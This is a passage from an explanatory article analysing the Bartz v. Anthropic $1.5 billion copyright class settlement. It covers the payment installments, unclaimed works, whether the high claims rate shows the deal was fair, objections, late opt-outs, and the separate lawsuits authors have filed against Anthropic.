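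Even in the second case, a publisher with 10,000 books would be due $3,400 at the same 34 cents per book, and JND could send that in one transfer. The order doesn't define "economically infeasible", so the parties and the judge would have to decide whether to pay only the owners whose shares were large enough to be worth sending.

Three other sums could add to the balance:

| Source | Most it could add | Per claimed work |
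|---|---|---|
| Unspent reserve for future costs | $18.2 million | $40.51 |
| Fees that the judge holds back for good | $10.2 million | $22.58 |
| Each claimed work whose claims all turn out to be invalid | About $3,063 | Less than 1 cent |

Little of the reserve is likely to be left over. JND's expenses should use about $15 million of it, and the rest has to cover the Special Master and other costs. The lawyers can't spend any of the reserve without the judge's permission, and each request has to include a detailed breakdown of the costs and a statement that they were reasonable.

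Nobody will know the final balance for some time, because co-owners who did not file have until about January 20, 2028, to collect their shares, and Cheng may still have disputes to decide. The parties must eventually file an accounting, which under the court's guidelines for class settlements should include the number and value of uncashed checks and the amount given to each charity.

Little money, if any, will probably go to charity. That is better for the authors and publishers whose legal claims led to the settlement. A charitable gift might help writers in general, but it would not compensate a particular novelist whose book Anthropic copied.

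### The owners who get nothing

The rule that raises payments for claimed works leaves the owners of unclaimed works with no money. Except for the few who opted out, these owners are bound by the release, and in return they receive only Anthropic's promise to destroy the pirated files.

Authors whose books nobody claimed are in a worse position than an author who did not file but whose publisher did, because JND has no claim to pay. Someone who self-published a listed book and discovers the settlement in December 2026 would have to persuade Judge Martínez-Olguín to accept a claim more than eight months late. The lawyers planned to submit a few such requests to her, but she allowed very few exceptions to the earlier opt-out deadline.

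Owners who never filed a claim probably won't share in a later redistribution. The order refers to redistributing money to "Settlement Class Members", which still includes them, but Writer Beware reads the settlement as sending the whole fund, after fees and expenses, to claimants. This is the more natural reading. JND has no payment instructions from owners who never filed, and including them would undo the effect of the claims deadline.

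In practice, owners of unclaimed works lost the payment more than the chance to sue. Few people with one book would have paid for a federal case against Anthropic, even with statutory damages available. A sole owner who filed a settlement claim could expect about $3,100, including interest. Like other class members, owners of unclaimed works keep any legal claims that the release does not cover.

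### Why the money comes in installments

Anthropic did not have to pay the whole $1.5 billion at once. The Guild set out the original schedule in April:

| Payment into the fund | Due |
|---|---|
| $300 million | Already paid by April 2026 |
| $300 million | Within five days of final approval |
| $450 million | Before September 25, 2026 |
| $450 million | Before September 25, 2027 |

The first three payments add up to $1.05 billion, or 70 percent of the total. JND therefore planned to pay claimants about 70 percent of their money in 2026 and the rest after Anthropic's last deposit.

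In their September status report, the authors' lawyers set the first installment at $2,203.56 per work. They expected to have $1.083 billion in the fund by then, including interest, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026). Anthropic deposited $1.05 billion, so about $33 million of the expected total was interest, or $73 per work.

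About $991 million of the $1.083 billion remains after deducting 70 percent of the lawyers' fees and all of the expenses, service awards and reserve. Divided by 449,731 works, that comes to $2,203.56 per work, exactly the lawyers' figure. Claimants therefore appear to have borne the full reserve in the first installment, while the lawyers wait for the remaining 30 percent of their fees.

The division also includes works whose owners are still disputing their shares. JND does not pay those owners in the first round, but it keeps $2,203.56 per work in the fund for them. Otherwise, owners with no dispute would receive more at the expense of those with one.

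The payment date slipped slightly. The settlement agreement called for payment within 28 days of taking full effect, but it let the lawyers choose a later date. In September, the lawyers promised payment by November 15, to leave owners time to check their shares. On October 23, they and Anthropic told the court to expect the first payments in the week of November 23, PayAuthors reported. The Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gave the same date a week before payment.

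### Did the payments go out?

Payments have begun. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology news site Paktechstan, cites a November 26 report in The Verge that Milan had confirmed receiving a payment. On November 27, the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website still described the payments as expected that week.

A sole owner received the full $2,203.56 for each undisputed work. An author splitting evenly with a publisher received $1,101.78.

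Wizards of the Coast, the company behind Dungeons & Dragons, owns about 400 of the listed books outright because it hired people to write them. The settlement did not require it to share the payments for these books, but it decided to pass all the money on to the writers, according to *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026), a report from Entangled Text, which sells writing software. At about $3,000 per book, the writers should receive around $1.2 million in total.

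Bloomsbury, the British publisher of Harry Potter, told investors on December 7 that it had received a first payment of £7.2 million ($9.3 million) from the settlement, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu traced the figure to the company's London Stock Exchange statement in *Anthropic, toplu telif davası kapsamında Harry Potter yayıncısı Bloomsbury’ye ilk ödemesini yaptı* (2026).

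Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the Works List. Half of the first installment for every title would have come to about $15.5 million. Bloomsbury received 60 percent of that, which equals half of the installment for about 8,400 titles.

Bloomsbury has not explained the difference. Disputes over shares probably explain part of it, since Bloomsbury receives nothing for a disputed title in the first round. Authors may also have recovered the rights to some titles, which would leave Bloomsbury with no share. The number of titles paid could be well above 8,400 if Bloomsbury shared some payments with other publishers, or well below it if Bloomsbury received more than half for some academic books.

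Bloomsbury's figure also casts doubt on Faisal's statement that the first round covered nearly 450,000 undisputed works. Nearly 450,000 is the number of works claimed, including those in dispute, so the number paid in November must be lower. JND has not published that number.

### The last $450 million

Anthropic's last deposit of $450 million is due around December 19, 2026, so claimants should not have to wait until September 2027 for it. Faisal reports that the settlement requires the deposit within 30 days of a qualifying funding event, and that Anthropic's stock market listing counts as one. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) gives the same 30-day period.

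The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World estimated in September that the second installment would be around $930 per work. The exact amount is $932.85 after deducting the remaining 30 percent of the fees, not counting interest on the last deposit. The two installments total about $3,136 per claimed work.

The Guild expects JND to send the second installment soon after Anthropic pays, according to Faisal, though JND has not announced a date.

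## What a high claims rate shows about fairness

The authors' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, treated claims as votes for the settlement. In March 2026, when owners had claimed 54 percent of the listed books, the lawyers told the court that class members had "voted overwhelmingly to accept" it. By the hearing in May, owners had claimed almost 93 percent.

The high claims rate is strong evidence that the money would reach the owners of listed books, but weak evidence that those owners thought the amount was fair. An owner who thought $3,000 was far too little still had good reason to claim it, because owners who didn't claim gave up the same legal rights and might get nothing.

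### The test for approval

Under Rule 23(e)(2), a judge deciding whether a class settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate" has to consider four things:

- whether the class representatives and the lawyers represented the class adequately
- whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length, as real opponents
- whether the class gets enough, given the risks and delay of a trial, the method of distributing the money and the lawyers' fees
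- whether the deal treats class members equitably relative to each other

Federal courts in California also use eight factors from *Churchill Village v. General Electric*, a 2004 appeals court decision, to judge whether a class settlement is fair. Four concern the bargain: the strength of the case, the risk and cost of continuing it, the risk of losing class status, and the amount offered. The others are how much evidence both sides had gathered, the lawyers' experience and views, the role of any government body (there was none here), and the reaction of class members.

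Most of Judge Martínez-Olguín's findings did not depend on the claims rate. The two sides had conducted 20 depositions, and Anthropic had handed over more than two million pages. The appeals court was still considering Anthropic's petition against class certification and could have broken up the class, and a loss at trial would have left class members with nothing.

The judge relied on the claims rate three times in the final approval order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She cited it alongside her finding that the methods for processing claims and distributing money were fair, as evidence that the class's response was "overwhelmingly favorable", and to overrule an objection about low turnout. Neither list of factors sets a minimum rate, and the settlement would probably have been approved with far fewer claims. The lawyers cited a case against the retailer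 1-800 Contacts, in which a 13.7 percent claims rate weighed heavily in favor of approval.

The claims rate is a natural measure of how well the money is distributed, because JND can pay a book's owners only if somebody claims the book. Using the rate to measure what owners think of the settlement requires more argument.

### From claims to approval

The lawyers' argument has roughly four steps:

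1. Class members learned about the settlement and its terms.
2. Anyone who disliked the terms could leave and sue.
3. Very few left, and owners claimed most of the books.
4. Class members therefore approve of the settlement.

The evidence that members knew about the deal is JND's mailing, which reached at least one potential owner for 99.5 percent of the works. But a single letter to a publisher can cover thousands of books without reaching any of their authors. Pierce Story, an objector, complained that JND had located only 66 percent of the authors on the list. The lawyers answered with the 99.5 percent figure, which counts works rather than authors and so doesn't resolve the complaint. They also pointed to the notices that JND sends to co-owners named in a claim. But an owner who first heard this way after February 9 could still claim money but could no longer leave the settlement.

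Two other objectors, Hampton and Chakanga, said the notice steered people toward filing and obscured what their claims might be worth. According to Authors Alliance, Chakanga added that thousands of pages of evidence and legal argument stayed sealed until January 21, 19 days before the opt-out deadline. Martínez-Olguín replied that the notice gave the full range of statutory damages, from $200 to $150,000 per work. Class members had 70 days from the first mailing to the final deadline, twice the 35 days in the court's guidelines. That was probably enough time for someone who read the notice, though earlier access to the sealed material could have helped an author considering a lawsuit.

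Owners could opt out of the settlement, but they would then receive no money unless they sued and won, or settled separately. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Learn About Your Four Options and Due Dates* warned that an owner who opted out would also prevent every co-owner of the book from being paid. An author who wanted to sue might therefore have had to cost a publisher $1,500 per book, perhaps while hoping to publish with it again.

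Inferring that people approve of the settlement because they filed a claim is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose a novelist thinks a jury would award $20,000 for a book. By March, the novelist can either file and receive about $1,500 after the publisher's half, or not file and risk receiving nothing. The release ends the legal claim either way. If the novelist files, the book counts toward the 91.3 percent claims rate, even though the novelist thinks a jury would have awarded far more.

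If claims arrived at a steady pace in early 2026, owners had claimed about 204,000 works by February 9, the last day to opt out. More than half of the works in the April count would then have been claimed after that deadline. The people who filed those later claims had already decided to stay in the settlement or missed their chance to leave, so their claims show only that they preferred some money to none.

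Some people filed claims and also objected to the settlement. Houghton had filed two claims but complained that the Works List was unclear. James Sills objected after the academic publisher Elsevier proposed to keep 88 percent of the payment for one of his books. If Elsevier filed a claim for that book, it counts as claimed despite his objection. Authors Alliance cautioned that large publishers may have claimed tens of thousands of works each, so the claims rate may be a poor measure of what individual authors thought.

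#### The companies that stayed

The lawyers have a better argument about large publishers. They pointed out that the class includes big corporations with a duty to their shareholders. A publisher with 10,000 listed books could have sought up to $1.5 billion in statutory damages on its own. It could afford to sue, so the cost of a lawsuit doesn't explain why it would accept a bad deal.

Opt-outs covered only 1,802 works, so no publisher with more listed books than that can have withdrawn its whole catalog. This is good evidence that well-advised owners with a lot at stake found $3,000 per work acceptable, but it doesn't show that the division between authors and publishers was fair, because a publisher could approve of both the total and a split that favored it.

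Individual authors could opt out and sue without paying a lawyer by the hour, because outside firms offered to represent them without charge unless they won. ClaimsHero, the firm that Alsup had required to correct its advertising, later sent recruiting emails saying that more than 1,000 authors and publishers had signed up to "potentially" pursue a case. Writer Beware, which received at least seven of these emails, stressed that word. Many of those who signed up may have owned unlisted books or wanted to sue other AI companies. Even with these offers available, only 350 valid opt-outs arrived in time.

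### Opt-outs and objections

Opting out is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction than filing is of satisfaction, because an owner who opts out gives up a payment. The numbers were tiny:

| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Works claimed by April 16 | 440,490 | 91.3% of listed works |
| Works opted out on time | 1,802 | 0.37% of listed works |
| Valid, timely opt-outs | 350 | 0.07% of potential members with delivered notices |
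| Objections or comments | 54 | 0.01% of potential members with delivered notices |

In *Churchill*, the appeals court upheld a settlement with 500 opt-outs and 45 objections in a class of 90,000. The opt-out rate was 0.56 percent, about eight times the rate in *Bartz*. The comparison is rough because nobody knows the exact size of the *Bartz* class, but its opt-out rate would be very low under any reasonable estimate.

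Some of the 54 objections or comments came from people outside the class, and a few supported the settlement. In March, the lawyers counted 41, including nine from nonmembers, and the 41 concerned only 119 works in total. In another case that January, Martínez-Olguín endorsed the usual rule that a small number of objections raises "a strong presumption" in a settlement's favor.

That presumption seems too generous. An objector has to write to a federal court, probably without a lawyer, for a small chance of improving the deal. The whole class shares the benefit of a successful objection, so most unhappy members would sensibly leave the work to someone else. Fifty-four letters therefore prove neither widespread anger nor widespread contentment.

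The lawyers also took objections from people whose books weren't on the list as a sign that the settlement was good, since so many of them wanted their books added. But many of those owners had registered their copyrights late or not at all and could expect little from a lawsuit. For them $3,000 would be an excellent deal, while the owners of listed books gave up much more valuable claims.

Endorsements from writers' groups are more direct evidence of approval, because these groups gave reasons. The Authors Guild, SFWA, Sisters in Crime, Novelists, Inc. and the Romance Writers of America jointly called the settlement "a genuine success". The Writers' Union of Canada reported "resounding support" among its members. Some of these groups had helped with the settlement or its notices, and a group's leaders don't speak for every member. Even so, a group that exists to defend authors would have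 had little reason to praise a deal most of its members hated.

#### Story's prediction

Early in 2026, when owners had claimed only about a third of the works, Story argued that the rate did "not bode well for full participation". Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection in two sentences, citing the 91.3 percent claims rate and the *Sierra* case.

The April figure proved the prediction wrong, at least for works. But Story was mistaken to treat a low early count as a bad sign for the settlement, and the lawyers were similarly mistaken to treat a higher one as the class's judgment of it. Much of the difference between the two counts came from when people, and probably large publishers in particular, filed their claims.

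### Was $3,000 enough?

Twenty people or companies objected that the payment was too small. Only the exclusion of books from the Works List drew more objections. The payment is 2 percent of the $150,000 that a jury can award for willful infringement. Some objectors also argued that Anthropic had gained far more than $1.5 billion from the books, or that the sum would not deter companies valued so highly.

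Martínez-Olguín answered that these objections did not rest on "a realistic assessment" of the risks and rewards of a trial. Anthropic might have persuaded a jury or an appeals court that its downloads were fair use, leaving the class with nothing. Even if the class had won, it could have received as little as $200 per work. The settlement pays about four times the ordinary minimum of $750. A study that the lawyers cited found that $750 is also the most common award in copyright cases.

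A simple calculation shows what objectors would have had to believe to prefer a trial. It ignores legal costs and years of delay, both of which favor settling:

| Average award per work at trial | Total for 482,460 works | Chance of winning that makes a trial worth $3,000 per work |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $362 million | Impossible, even with certain victory |
| $3,000 | $1.4 billion | 100% |
| $10,000 | $4.8 billion | 30% |
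| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | 10% |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | 2% |

The objectors' view had some basis. Alsup had called the authors' case on the downloading strong, and a jury might well have awarded more than the minimum for deliberate piracy. A 50% chance of winning $10,000 per work would be worth $5,000, well above the settlement's per-work amount.

But the largest awards were the least likely to survive. Martínez-Olguín quoted an earlier ruling in a privacy case against Facebook, warning that a multibillion-dollar verdict for a large class might violate the defendant's due process rights. A judge could have cut the award, and appeals could have taken years. Anthropic's finances might also have changed in the meantime.

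The legal test requires a reasonable price, not the best possible one, and the deal meets it fairly comfortably. Alsup, who had once feared that the lawyers would force a settlement on authors, eventually said, "I don't see how you can get a better deal". The claims rate is almost no evidence that the price was reasonable, because owners would have filed for $3,000 whether their legal claims were worth $1,000 or $10,000.

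Objectors also disagreed about whether every book should earn the same amount. Dale Carson wanted more for books with an important function than for "fiction and humor". The lawyers replied that Anthropic had downloaded millions of files at a time without regard to any book's value. Equal payments are cheap to administer and avoid hundreds of thousands of arguments about merit. They are least attractive to owners of unusually valuable books, who had the most to gain by leaving the settlement.

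### The hearing on May 14

Class members and others put some of these arguments to Martínez-Olguín in person or by video at the fairness hearing. She gave each objector two minutes, which Authors Alliance thought noticeably limited what they could say. She had refused law professor Lea Bishop's request to speak because Bishop was not a class member.

Robert Jacobson compared the $3,000 with the $150,000 maximum and argued that nobody could judge what share was fair without knowing how Anthropic had used each book. Ramsey Hootman asked why one payment should be enough if the company went on profiting from the books. George Tombs also objected to continuing use. Four others, Stacy Werner, Victoria Pinder, Matthew Chase and Natasha Grace, spoke mainly about missing registrations, pseudonyms and books registered in groups.

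James Bartolomei, a lawyer for several objectors, asked for another 35 days for members to opt out. The settlement website had never carried Alsup's fair use order, which members would need in order to judge how strong Anthropic's defense was. According to Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement*, he argued that reopening the deadline would take no money from anyone who had filed. That isn't quite right, because an author who opted out could also take away a co-owner's payment. Martínez-Olguín later rejected the request, saying the order had been available on the court's own website.

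Justin Nelson, a lawyer for the class, told the judge that the reasons for approval "have only gotten stronger". Courthouse News reported him as saying that nearly 93 percent of the class had filed claims, but that figure was the share of works for which claims were filed.

The judge asked mostly about legal fees and costs and did not rule that day. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* describes her written order in July as more thorough, answering the objections at some length.

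### Late requests to leave

The 350 opt-outs don't include everyone who wanted to leave the settlement. At least ten more people or companies asked to opt out after February 9, and Martínez-Olguín accepted only two. Anyone who asks late must show "excusable neglect", meaning a good enough reason for missing the deadline.

The two successful requests came from Laura Esquivel, the Mexican author of *Like Water for Chocolate*, and her nephew, Jordi Castells. He filed a week late, and she filed on March 30, after her stroke. The class lawyers had asked the judge to refuse both requests because Esquivel and Castells had not shown that the other owners of their six books agreed. Esquivel replied that the official notice let any one owner opt out alone. Martínez-Olguín allowed both without requiring anyone else's consent.

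Donald Passman, the entertainment lawyer, had a weaker excuse. He asked a publisher about the settlement on April 17 and had a notice stamped as received on May 13, but didn't write to the court until June 30. The judge also worried that letting people leave months after the deadline would undermine the settlement's finality. She refused to consider Passman's backup objection because it was also late.

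These rulings seem reasonable. Anthropic paid to end the case, and it could not know which claims the settlement would resolve if owners could leave at any time. But Passman now counts among the members who stayed, despite asking to leave. Others may also have discovered the deadline too late and seen no point in writing.

### Authors who sued on their own

Several groups of owners have brought their own lawsuits instead of taking part in a class:

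| Case | Filed | Plaintiffs | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carreyrou v. Anthropic* | December 2025 | Six authors, one of whom later dropped out | Mediation due by June 14, 2027 |
| Chicken Soup for the Soul's suit | March 17, 2026 | A publisher | Continuing separately in July 2026 |
| *Gilbert v. Anthropic* | May 26, 2026 | One author, without a lawyer | Amended complaint filed July 7, 2026 |
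| *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* | June 17, 2026 | 102 authors in the amended complaint | Anthropic's request to dismiss fully argued on paper October 9, 2026 |

The journalist John Carreyrou and the other authors in his case want a jury to set damages for each book. Their complaint criticizes class settlements for resolving valuable claims for "pennies on the dollar". The Bartz settlement's $3,000 per book is 2% of the $150,000 statutory maximum. They sued several AI companies together, but a judge split the case by defendant in June 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

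The part against Anthropic is now also called *Cambronne v. Anthropic*. PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) reports that on October 1 the two sides chose private mediation. The court requires parties to choose some way of trying to resolve a dispute, so this doesn't mean a settlement is near.

Chicken Soup for the Soul sued eight technology companies over hundreds of its books. *Chicken Soup for the Soul Sues AI Firms for Copyright Infringement* (Nawotka, 2026) describes the suit as another challenge to the use of class actions in AI copyright cases. A publisher with hundreds of books can spread the cost of a lawsuit over many possible awards, which an author with one book can't do.

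Daniel Gilbert is representing himself in a Massachusetts case over one book, *Hacking World of Warcraft*, which he co-wrote in 2007, according to PayAuthors' *An author who opted out of the Bartz settlement sues Anthropic* (2026). His publisher, Wiley, had filed a claim for the book, but his opt-out made the claim worthless. Gilbert wants to keep any award for himself. His contract gives the author the whole recovery if the publisher declines to pursue an infringer, and Gilbert says Wiley did not answer his request within 30 days. If the court agrees, he will avoid the even split that many authors in the settlement resented.

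The *Shakespeare* plaintiffs have also sued Dario Amodei and Ben Mann personally. They accuse Anthropic of uploading pirated books to other people while downloading them, and each wants a separate jury trial. In *Anthropic's reply* (PayAuthors, 2026), the company argues that the complaint describes what file-sharing software can do, not what Anthropic did, and that the *Bartz* settlement already released the claims over eight of the works.

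Anthropic's most dangerous defense may be the three-year limit on copyright suits. In the Carreyrou case, Anthropic argued that it had disclosed its use of Books3 in a paper published online in December 2021, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic moves to dismiss John Carreyrou's lawsuit filed by 5 authors* (2026). If the three years began then, the time to sue over Books3 ran out a year before Carreyrou filed. Anthropic has also raised the time limit against the *Shakespeare* plaintiffs.

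If that defense succeeds, authors who opted out will have given up about $3,136 per book, before any publisher's share, and received nothing. This risk is another reason a low opt-out rate doesn't prove that members liked the deal. A cautious author could have thought the payment much too small and still accepted it to avoid the risk of suing.

In July, Writer Beware estimated that the separate suits represented about a third of the writers who had opted out. The others had given up their payments but had not, as far as it knew, gone to court. Some may still be preparing to sue, though the longer they wait, the more they risk missing the legal deadline.
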